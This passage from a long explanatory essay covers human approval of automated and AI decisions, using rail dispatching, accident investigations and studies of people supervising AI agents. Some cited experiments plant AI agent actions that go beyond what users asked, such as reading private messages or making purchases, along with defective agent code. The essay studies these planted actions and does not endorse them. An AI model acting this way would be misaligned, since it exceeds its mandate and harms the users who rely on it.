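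The operators had also had a hectic morning. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the US electricity research institute EPRI, counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage. They switched one reactor in the south six times in three hours. In one ten-minute period, they disconnected 17 reactors, brought five lines into service and changed two voltage settings on a direct-current link.

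Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power stations in Spain, paid for the EPRI review, so they had an interest in findings that blame the grid operator. The operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), has the opposite interest and argues that its reactors worked correctly and that some generators failed to absorb reactive power as the rules required. In its view, reactors cannot make up for generators that should adjust continuously, because a reactor is either on or off.

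ENTSO-E's panel supports part of each account. It found several contributing factors, including the slow switching of reactors. Some conventional generators had not controlled voltage as required, and renewable ones mostly did not respond to voltage because Spanish rules had them absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. Power Magazine reports that, in the panel's simulations, larger reserves for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Faster switching would have made more of the existing reserves available, but it is uncertain whether that would have been enough.

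The panel recommends that shunt reactors be controlled automatically and that generators respond to voltage wherever possible. It also recommends that operators be able to see their reserves in real time and that Spain keep to the narrower voltage range used elsewhere in Europe. These recommendations are voluntary. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) quotes Red Eléctrica as saying it "did not fail" and reports its claim that Spain has already adopted, or is adopting, many of the recommendations.

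Automatic switching of this kind already exists elsewhere. According to EPRI, the French grid operator uses it for about half of its comparable equipment. During a seven-second fault in Sweden in 2022, 35 devices switched automatically in quick succession and helped prevent a collapse.

In Spain, people still had important decisions to make, but much earlier. A generator became unavailable the night before, and nobody replaced it. As a result, the number of generators scheduled to control voltage was the lowest of the year. Operators had hours to schedule another, compared with 57 seconds to connect the right reactors.

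### When delay is a safeguard

The blackout is also evidence against acting as fast as possible. Some generators disconnected instantly when a short delay would have let a brief voltage spike pass. The automatic schemes that cut off customers to save the grid worked as intended but could not stop the collapse, because engineers had designed them mainly for a shortage of generation. EPRI warns that such schemes can make high voltage worse.

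Rapid switching by people has a similar weakness. Control rooms typically run software every five to fifteen minutes to simulate what could go wrong next. Operators who make many changes between two runs may put the grid into a dangerous state without knowing it. According to EPRI, operators therefore commonly pause between switching actions. A pause gives them time to see whether the last action worked.

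The trading firm Knight Capital showed how much damage fast automation can do when nothing slows it down. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the case. It is a settlement with the US securities regulator, the SEC, in which the firm neither admitted nor denied the findings. Starting on 27 July 2012, Knight installed new code on the servers that sent its customers' orders to the stock market. A technician missed one of the eight servers, which still contained an old function that the firm had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once activated that function.

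When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server started sending orders and kept sending them after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades, roughly 1,500 a second. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up as the market opened, but their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display the firm's limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account had a $2 million limit, but it was not connected to anything that could stop the orders. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which activated the old function there as well.

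Nobody could have approved Knight's 1,500 trades a second. But another technician could have checked the installation over several days, and the SEC concludes that a simple double-check could have averted the disaster. Knight needed a slow human check before the software went live and a fast automatic stop afterwards. Requiring approval for each trade would have been unnecessary and would have destroyed the firm's business.

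Train dispatching is slow enough for a person to approve each recommendation, so the railway has to compare the harm caused by waiting for approval with the harm that approval prevents. Suppose one dispatcher receives 40 recommendations an hour and takes an average of one minute to review each, and each recommendation stays useful for five minutes. As in the earlier examples, 2 percent are wrong, the catch rate is 75 percent and the false rejection rate is 5 percent. A correct overtaking saves two minutes of total delay, and a wrong one adds ten. For simplicity, the dispatcher still reads recommendations that have expired.

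Compared with carrying out every recommendation automatically, human approval stops about 80 percent of the wrong ones, because the dispatcher rejects some and others lapse. This reduces train delay by an average of about 10 seconds per recommendation. But approval also stops 23 percent of the correct recommendations, mostly because they lapse, and that adds 27 seconds. Overall, human approval adds about 17 seconds of delay per recommendation. It would not increase delay overall only if each wrong recommendation caused at least about 28 minutes of delay, instead of the current ten.

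If the same dispatcher could answer every recommendation in time, sign-off would save about three seconds per recommendation. Most of the delay in this example therefore comes from the queue, and a railway could reduce it by sending the dispatcher fewer recommendations.

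## How well do people catch a machine's errors?

The worked examples so far assume that a dispatcher catches 75 percent of wrong recommendations, which may be too high. In three experiments published in 2026, people overseeing AI agents caught about 14, 39 and 60 percent of the errors that researchers had planted. An *AI agent* is a system that carries out a task through its own series of actions, such as running commands or sending messages. The results differ partly because the tasks did, but a catch rate also depends on both how well people can tell wrong outputs from right ones and how ready they are to reject an output.

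### Sensitivity and threshold

Psychologists use *signal detection theory* to distinguish a dispatcher's ability to spot errors from their readiness to reject recommendations. In this theory, each recommendation looks more or less suspicious to the dispatcher. Wrong recommendations look more suspicious on average than right ones, but the two groups overlap because some errors look sensible and some good advice looks odd. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the two groups. The *threshold* is the level of suspicion at which the dispatcher rejects a recommendation. With a lower threshold, the dispatcher catches more errors but also rejects more good advice. With greater sensitivity, the dispatcher can catch more errors while rejecting less good advice.

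Suppose 10 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and a dispatcher rejects 70 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the correct ones. The dispatcher catches seven errors and misses three, but also rejects about 50 of the 990 correct recommendations, so only about one rejection in eight is justified.

If the impressions in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false rejection rate), where *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations. Here *d′* is 0.52 − (−1.64), or about 2.2. The first three rows of the table show the same dispatcher with different thresholds. The dispatcher in the last row has a sensitivity of 3, perhaps from having better information.

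| Dispatcher | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Errors that pass | Correct outputs rejected | Share of rejections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to reject | 91 percent | 20 percent | 1 | 198 | 4 percent |
| As in the example | 70 percent | 5 percent | 3 | 50 | 12 percent |
| Slow to reject | 44 percent | 1 percent | 6 | 10 | 31 percent |
| Slow to reject, better informed | 75 percent | 1 percent | 2 or 3 | 10 | 43 percent |

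The best threshold for rejecting advice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the earlier calculation, a correct overtaking saved two minutes and a wrong one added ten. With those figures, the dispatcher in the second row saves 70 minutes by catching seven errors and loses 100 by rejecting good advice, so the trains would run better without the check. The slow-to-reject dispatcher saves 44 minutes and loses 20. If a single wrong output could kill someone, being quick to reject would make more sense, even though 96 percent of the rejections would be mistakes.

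Given these numbers, a conscientious approver can learn to stop rejecting. A dispatcher who finds out how each decision turned out will see that seven in eight rejections were wrong and 99.7 percent of acceptances were right. On a railway, dispatchers may learn more from the effort and complaints that rejections cause than from results, since nobody sees how the trains would have run under a rejected plan.

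### Approving an AI agent's actions

Software developers now face this kind of decision all day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes programs on the developer's computer, and in manual mode it asks for approval before it runs commands or modifies files. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of these requests. By August the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

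If 99 percent of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99 percent of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Better evidence is that, by Anthropic's count, 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed the approval requests or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, which can do the most damage.

To measure the catch rate, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for.

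Anthropic published this result to explain why it was making an automatic check the default instead of manual approval, so a low figure helped its case. The testers had no projects of their own at risk and may have read less carefully than a developer would at work. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been the people who clicked fastest from the start. Even so, catching an obvious danger only 14 percent of the time is alarming.

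People did much better in a shorter and more varied task. In Yan's (2026) *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 people without a software background approved or refused each of an assistant's 18 actions during a simulated day. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants blocked 59.6 percent of these and about 6 percent of the actions the task required. They took about eight seconds per decision.

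One of the seven wrong actions was a telephone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 participants allowed, perhaps because they thought it was helpful. Excluding that call, participants caught about 68 percent of the wrong actions. These rates are close to those in the 1,000-output example, but nearly nine in ten refusals were justified because 7 of the 18 actions were wrong. If one action in a hundred were wrong, about one refusal in eleven would be justified at the same rates.

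Yan also tested whether people check better when they have less to check. For another 44 participants, a model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten for review, including all seven that went too far. These participants blocked 53.9 percent. The results show no sign of a benefit, though the groups are too small to rule out a modest one. A railway that sends its dispatchers fewer recommendations will shorten the queue, but it can't assume that they will catch a larger share of the errors.

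### Hidden defects in computer code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 programmers, who had more time and better means of checking. Each gave a coding agent six small tasks. In two of the six, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a defect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run it on their own examples, or question the agent.

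They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39 percent. In 79 percent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. An investigator would therefore learn very little from A. Muster's answer to "How sure are you?" in an approval record.

The six beginner programmers fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, although these are small groups. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to how many defects people fixed. Participants spent almost eleven minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and less than six on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

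A recent failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Right after a task in which the agent's code visibly failed, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects. When a faultless task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. With so few cases, the size of the difference is uncertain. Participants saw the results of their work after the first round, and the share of defects they fixed rose from 28 percent in that round to 51 percent in the second. The feedback may have caused this, or participants may just have become used to the tasks.

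### Do explanations help?

An approval screen can show both a recommendation and the reasons for it. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied such displays for an agent that operates a web browser. The existing display listed the agent's steps, with summaries and screenshots. In the first study, 12 employees of a technology firm supervised the agent on tasks such as working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of 12 attempts at the aquarium task ended in a wrong answer.

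In another task, the participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping basket and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

The researchers then built a display that shows the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test, 12 people found errors faster with the display, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably.

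Each study had only 12 people, so a small gain in accuracy could easily have gone unnoticed. But the result fits earlier research, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues summarise: explanations often fail to improve people's decisions or their judgement of when to rely on AI.

Explanations have the same weakness at X, where "seven minutes of delay instead of nine" looks as convincing when 567's branch is closed as when it is open. People need independent information, such as the signallers' log, to spot the error. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and so must supervise agents during the work.

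### Errors that hardly ever occur

Experimenters usually plant many errors because they would otherwise need an enormous number of participants. A mature dispatching system should make far fewer errors, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first measured this effect in visual search. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, their participants missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did.

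Experts at work show the same pattern. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the planted cancers in that workload, where only about 1 percent of the images showed cancer. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the images showed cancer, and missed 12 percent.

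Evans and colleagues suggest that people raise their threshold for reporting a target when targets are rare. That would also reduce false alarms, which fell from 27 to 20 percent, though this could be due to chance. On the simple model above, such a small shift would raise misses only to about 17 percent. Either the real drop in false alarms was larger than measured, or something else also made the radiologists miss cancers in the clinic.

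People may miss rare errors partly because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) concluded from an experiment with 60 people that this is the main reason people miss rare targets (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). Telling a dispatcher to be stricter might lower their threshold for flagging an error, but it won't stop their mind from wandering.

People may be most likely to miss the rarest errors. In a search game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. A dispatcher might become good at spotting the software's usual mistakes and still miss rare ones.

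*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists some obvious remedies that have failed. Showing searchers which parts of an image they had not yet looked at did not help, and neither did forcing them to wait before answering. Designers who disable the "accept" button for a few seconds may therefore find that this does not help either.

Planting known targets among the real ones has worked better. In an experiment with 102 students, Becker's team added 50 test images with feedback to 250 ordinary ones, of which 10 percent contained a target. The students found more of the real targets, with no noticeable rise in false alarms. In another experiment, the benefit depended on how often the test images contained the same kind of target. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, bursts of frequent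 targets in an earlier experiment raised both catches and false alarms, so whether false alarms rise may depend on how the tests are done.

### Following wrong advice

In the search experiments, nobody told people what to look for in a particular image. A recommendation adds a difficulty because it suggests an answer before the person has looked. Aviation psychologists studied this problem long before today's AI.

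*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students kept a simulated aircraft on course while responding to gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that told them when to respond and how. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of them.

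Aviation Today (2000) wrote that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's result should cause alarm about cockpit design. However, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. The aid prevented more errors than it caused, but it caused errors of a kind that students without it hardly ever made.

On average, the students thought the aid announced only 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent. They followed it anyway, which suggests that doubting a machine in general does little to make people check a particular instruction.

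In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka's team tried to reduce these errors. Telling participants that they must verify each instruction made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside it. Participants who were taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they were no better at noticing events that the aid failed to announce.

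Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the EU AI Act for making the provider responsible for awareness of automation bias when the bias arises in the deployer's workplace. They also doubt that regulators can enforce this rule, because it is often hard to establish what an unbiased overseer would have decided. The NASA experiment suggests that awareness helps but leaves many errors uncaught. Even after the best training, students followed over 40 percent of the wrong instructions.

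Trained professionals make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found both kinds among airline pilots in a simulator. When the pilots explained their decisions, they were also likely to remember confirming signs that had not been there. An investigator who interviews A. Muster after a bad overtaking could get a sincere but false account of what was on the screen.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to standard categories for the likelihood of cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

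| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80 percent | 20 percent |
| Moderately experienced | 81 percent | 25 percent |
| Very experienced | 82 percent | 46 percent |

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the suggestions were simulated, so the experiment measures how radiologists respond to what they believe is AI advice, not how they work with a real product. Choosing the wrong category also doesn't always mean missing a cancer.

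AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade press report, describes a study in which readers typically found 71 percent of cancers, but only 39 percent when the AI had marked the image as clear. They also spent less time looking at the site of the cancer in those cases. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the AI marked aneurysms that did not exist. Inexperienced readers judged 63 percent of those scans unremarkable without the AI, but only 23 percent with it. The very experienced readers did not change their ratings. Only nine readers took part, so this is weak evidence that the AI's errors don't sway experts, especially as they did sway the experts in the mammography experiment.

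### Losing the practice that checking requires

In her 1983 essay "Ironies of automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation undermines the people who supervise it. Dissanayake and colleagues summarise her argument as follows: a machine takes over the routine work and leaves a person to supervise, but doing the routine work gave that person the experience to step in when the machine fails.

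A train dispatcher who plans overtakings by hand learns how long a freight train takes to clear a particular set of points. That knowledge would fade slowly over years of accepting the software's recommendations. If the software then gave no advice during a major disruption because it could not find a plan that met its quality limit, the dispatcher would have to solve an unusually hard problem without recent practice on easier ones. A new colleague who had only ever worked with the software might never have had that practice.

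The evidence is better for the first part of the argument, that skilled people catch more errors, than for the second, that automation wears skill away. The results for programmers and radiologists fit the first part. For the second, one of the 12 people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said that their coding skills were "getting rusty", but this is only an impression. Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, expect train drivers to lose skills when trains drive themselves under supervision. They base this on an analysis of Swedish drivers' tasks, not on tests of drivers before and after automation.

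Signallers in the London simulator experiment scored best with automatic route setting, despite the platform closure. That is somewhat reassuring, but they already knew how to work manually, so the experiment cannot show how someone who had always relied on the software would cope.

Sign-off should preserve more of dispatchers' skill than full automation does, because they still have to judge each plan. But judging a plan is easier than making one, and approving it unread takes no skill. A railway that accepts Bainbridge's argument would have dispatchers regularly plan by hand, perhaps in a simulator. If they practised with real trains, the railway would accept a little extra delay.

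### Where people improve on the machine

Human checks can still help when people are better at the task than the AI. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite, combined 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. But when the people were better at the task than the AI, the combination tended to do better than either alone. Adding a weaker judge to a stronger one is often harmful, because the weaker judge overrules good decisions as well as bad ones.

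Dispatchers are unlikely to beat an optimiser at arithmetic, but they may have information it lacks. Suppose four of the ten wrong recommendations in the example would send a train towards track that the signaller has just closed after a telephone call. A signaller who rejects those four and accepts everything else catches only 40 percent of the errors but makes no false rejections. Using the same delay figures as before, this saves 40 minutes per 1,000 recommendations, whereas the more suspicious dispatcher, who catches 70 percent of the errors, loses 30 minutes.

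The signaller and the dispatcher behave differently because the signaller relies on a fact and the dispatcher on an impression. A fact that contradicts the recommendation shows that it is wrong, so the signaller can catch more errors without also rejecting more correct recommendations. The best human check may therefore look lazy to an observer, because it involves few rejections and little time on each decision.

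But people can miss a machine's errors even when they have the information to catch them. Skitka's students had perfectly reliable gauges in front of them and still followed most of the wrong instructions. The signaller is better placed because the telephone call comes first and has to be answered, whereas the students had to look for the contradiction.

People can also judge whether a proposal matches what they want. Users of Claude Code reject only 3 percent of requests to run a command, but they reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents for approval, according to Anthropic. Many of the rejected plans would probably have worked but weren't what the user had in mind. Plans also come up less often than commands and contain more information about what will happen, so people may find them more worth reading. The railway equivalent would be for a dispatcher to approve a strategy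 for the next hour, such as holding all freight trains during a disruption, and leave the individual overtakings to the software.

### How far the results apply to signallers

Most of the people in these experiments were students, programmers or radiologists. Nobody has published a catch rate for dispatchers using ADA-PMB, and DB's 70 percent acceptance figure does not measure how many errors they catch. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues more broadly that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks that reveal little about how people work.

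Signallers have some advantages over the people in the experiments. They have passed examinations, they know their own stretch of line, they hear about closures directly, and their mistakes delay real passengers.

Other differences put signallers at a disadvantage. The share of wrong outputs was 30 percent in the main part of the mammography experiment and 39 percent in Yan's, and a railway would not keep software that was wrong so often. When errors are rarer, people will probably catch a smaller share of them. Signallers also work whole shifts and have other tasks. In a Dutch simulation of trains that drive themselves under a driver's supervision, Dressler and colleagues found that traffic controllers' workload rose because the information about the automatic trains did not fit the existing traffic management system.

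A catch rate of 75 percent is believable for errors that contradict something the signaller already knows. It is too optimistic for errors that look sensible on the screen, where a rate below 50 percent would be a safer assumption until a railway has measured the actual rate.

It is possible to measure how well people catch a machine's errors. Many countries require airports to use a system that projects a fictitious gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a traveller's bag and then notifies the screener that it was a test. According to Becker and colleagues, airports use it to train screeners and monitor their performance. A dispatching system could likewise occasionally show a false recommendation, such as one that ignores a closure in the signallers' log, and discard any approval before it reached the signaller.

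If the true catch rate is about 70 percent, 80 such tests would measure it to within roughly ten percentage points. At one test per shift, a single desk staffed around the clock in three shifts would need about four weeks to complete them. The tests would have to cover several kinds of error, because a dispatcher who has learned to look for ignored closures may still overlook a train that is too long for the loop.

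## What has gone wrong when a person was the safeguard?

Accident investigations can show how a human check fails when lives or large sums of money depend on it, something experiments rarely show. Most of the cases below involve older automation, not today's AI. In each, a machine did the routine work and a person had to approve, check or correct something.

### Overriding a correct machine: Bad Aibling, 2016

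On 9 February 2016, two passenger trains collided head-on on a single-track line in Bavaria, between Bad Aibling and Kolbermoor. Eleven people died that day and another died two months later. The interlocking had correctly prevented the signal for one of the trains from clearing, but the signaller bypassed the interlocking.

Germany's rail accident investigator, the Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung (BEU), reconstructed his actions in its official report, *Zugkollision, 09.02.2016, Bad Aibling* (2018). He controlled both the Bad Aibling and Kolbermoor stations from Bad Aibling. The timetable required train 79506 to wait at Kolbermoor until train 79505 arrived from Bad Aibling.

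| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| By 06:38 | The signaller sets a route for 79506 from Kolbermoor towards Bad Aibling, and then forgets it |
| From 06:39 | He tries to clear the signal at Bad Aibling for 79505, and the interlocking refuses |
| 06:43 | He lets 79505 leave Bad Aibling on a substitute signal |
| 06:45 | He uses a second substitute signal further along the line, and 79506 leaves Kolbermoor on time |
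| 06:46:20 | He makes an emergency call that does not reach the drivers |
| 06:47:02 | The collision short-circuits the overhead line |

A *substitute signal* lets a train pass a main signal that is at stop. The signaller could switch one on by pressing two buttons, and the interlocking did not check whether another train was coming. A counter recorded each use, and he had to explain each one in a log. After the accident, his manager told him to write that morning's entries, and he did so from memory.

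When the signal would not clear, he assumed the equipment was faulty. The cause was the route he had set at Kolbermoor, which he could still have cancelled, but the control panel made that route hard to notice. On the neighbouring stretch of line, the track diagram lit up yellow when a train had permission to enter. On this stretch it stayed dark, and the only clue near the buttons he was using was a small square light that did not show the direction of travel. In 1984 the railway's head office had told regional offices to fit equipment with direction indicators on lines like this, as money allowed, but nobody had done so here.

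The signaller checked the track before using the substitute signals. The panel correctly showed both sections as empty, because train 79506 was still standing at Kolbermoor. He needed to know whether another train already had permission to enter, which the panel could not show. The rules did not allow this shortcut in his situation, but they were scattered across several documents, and the local instructions were partly wrong.

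He realised his mistake with 42 seconds left. The radio had two kinds of emergency call. He had never made a real emergency call before, and he chose the kind that went to track workers and neighbouring signallers. According to the BEU, the other kind could have prevented the collision, since the trains could stop from 100 kilometres an hour within about 300 metres.

He had also been playing a game on his phone for about 22 of the 31 minutes up to 06:40:47. An analysis for the BEU concluded that this contributed to his confusion about where the trains were due to pass each other. The BEU could not establish whether he would have forgotten the route without the game. His tasks filled only about half his time. Pachl (2019), in *Sicherheitsempfehlungen der BEU nach dem Unfall von Bad Aibling*, observes that nearly all recent German accidents caused by signallers' errors happened at small, quiet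 signal boxes. An approver with too little to do can therefore be as much of a concern as one with a long queue.

In December 2016, a court in Traunstein sentenced the signaller, whom news reports call a dispatcher, to three and a half years in prison. The court found him guilty of 12 counts of involuntary manslaughter and 85 of negligent bodily harm, according to *German dispatcher jailed for fatal train crash* (2016) in Malaysia's The Sun. He had confessed. DW's *Bad Aibling dispatcher handed jail time* (2016) reports that prosecutors wanted four years, the defence wanted two and a half, and the legal maximum was five.

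Pachl argues that the trial focused too much on the phone and hardly considered why the other safeguards had failed. The BEU's full report, which covers those safeguards, came out almost two years after the verdict. It recommends a single emergency button, better displays, clearer rules, more simulator training and restrictions on the substitute signal.

DB's infrastructure company had already changed two rules by then. When a signal will not clear, the signaller must now first assume that they have forgotten a step or that traffic is the reason, and may treat it as a fault only after ruling out both. The first train that passes a signal at stop on special authority must run slowly enough to stop within the distance the driver can see. Both rules come from Switzerland. The second is probably more reliable, because it protects passengers even if the signaller is wrong. A technical block would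 be better still, and the BEU suggests one that disables the substitute signal when a train has permission to come the other way.

### A wrong display: the Cambrian line, 2017

The signaller at Bad Aibling had the information he needed somewhere on his panel, but the signallers on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales did not. Trains there receive their speed limits by radio. On 20 October 2017, four trains ran without the temporary limits that should have protected people at level crossings, while the control room's screen wrongly showed all the limits in force.

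*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), traces the loss to an automatic restart just after 23:00 the previous evening. Such restarts happened ten to twelve times a year. After this one, the computer that sends instructions to trains did not receive the temporary speed limits again. Staff followed their usual procedure, saw the limits on the screen and let traffic resume.

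At about 10:02 the next morning, a train passed through a limit of 30 kilometres an hour at about 80. The limit gave people at a level crossing enough time to see a train coming. With a view of 200 metres along the track, for example, they would have 24 seconds to cross before a train at 30 kilometres an hour arrived, and nine seconds at 80. Nobody was hurt. The driver reported the missing limit, and a technician then found that no train was receiving any of the seven temporary limits on the line.

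The system's designer, Ansaldo STS, had relied on signallers to compare the display with the limits that should be in force. This comparison was meant to be the independent check of the data that European safety standards called for. But a single software failure could affect both the data sent to trains and the display. Signallers would have seen nothing wrong on the display, however carefully they looked.

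This is a real example of the shared-data problem at X. It also shows that people can overlook such a weakness when they approve a design. Network Rail and an independent safety assessor both had to review the design documents, but neither noticed that the documents did not clearly define how the display would get correct data.

The driver could notice the error because he had another source, the weekly notices that British drivers must read. These list temporary speed limits, including on lines without trackside signs. Even so, the drivers of the first three trains that morning reported nothing. Four trains are too few to estimate reliably how often drivers would catch such an error, but it would be unwise to rely on the next driver noticing.

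RAIB recommended a technical solution that would remove the need for signallers to verify the limits after a restart, rather than asking them to check more carefully. It also recommended better safety checks on software and better data for investigating failures. The rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, followed up all five recommendations over several years. In a letter for the regulator, Stewart (2024) reports the last two as closed.

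### Too little time and too much trust: Patriot missiles, 2003

An air defence crew that thinks a missile is approaching cannot wait for a further check as easily as the signallers on the Cambrian line could have held the trains for one. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft. On 23 March they destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April they shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing the pilot.

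The Patriot's radar and software track an object and classify it by how it flies. According to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, whose findings came out in 2004, the software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for this class were very broad. The battery sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but the Tornado did not answer, probably because its equipment had failed.

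The crew had about a minute to decide. Their battery was operating on its own, and much of its communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they had a poor picture of the air traffic around them. The board found that they had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had trained too little in recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

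This crew gave its approval and followed the rules for self-defence. But the approval added little protection, because the main evidence on the screen was the classification itself. The missing answer to the electronic query could mean either an enemy missile or a friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter, even though it looked like independent confirmation of the classification.

It is less clear that anyone meant to approve the shot at the F/A-18. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes how a false track made it seem that a ballistic missile was approaching. A battalion officer ordered a battery to bring its launchers to "ready". The people involved thought they still had a decision to make, but the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The same mistake can happen with an approval screen if staff don't know whether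 the system waits for their approval or acts unless they veto it.

In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described the Patriot's operation as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changing the software, displays and training. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties within range of dozens of batteries, so the Patriots may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With that many chances for a mistake, even a very rare error was likely to happen at least once.

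A human check is hardest to design for cases like this, where people can die whether the operator approves or refuses. If the crew had refused to fire at a real missile, they could have died. The pilots at Überlingen had even less time. Better identification and communication before such an emergency can help more than another confirmation button during it.

### A wrong answer from a person: Austin, 2026

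On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a driverless Waymo car had stopped for a school bus when a person gave it the wrong answer. Lack of time was not the obvious problem, because the car was already stopped.

The account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. Its details may change. At about 7:55 in the morning, the bus was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals. The Waymo car, coming the other way with nobody inside, was the first vehicle to stop.

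Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo's software sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before the assistant replied "No". The Waymo drove on while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. There was no crash.

The arrangement had a safe default because the car waited until someone answered, but a wrong "no" could remove that protection and could have killed a child. A wrong "yes" would only have kept an empty car waiting. Waymo could reduce this risk by keeping the car stopped whenever its cameras detect a stop arm, whatever the assistant answers. That would work like an interlocking, but its reliability would depend on how well the cameras recognise stop arms.

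The NTSB has not yet published what the assistant saw or how long the assistant took to reply. A poor video image, a confusing question and carelessness would each need a different remedy. The passing cars may also have made the bus look as if it was no longer loading, but this is speculation.

Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software, but a software update would not necessarily prevent a mistake by a remote assistant. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the school year began. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another case in Austin on 25 March. School Bus Fleet, a trade publication, describes a Senate investigation into driverless-car companies' use of remote assistants.

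### Too many warnings: Citigroup, 2022

The Austin assistant received one short question. A trader at Citigroup in London received 711 warnings at once.

On 2 May 2022, the trader wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, the trader mistakenly entered that value in the field for the number of units, which created a basket worth $444 billion.

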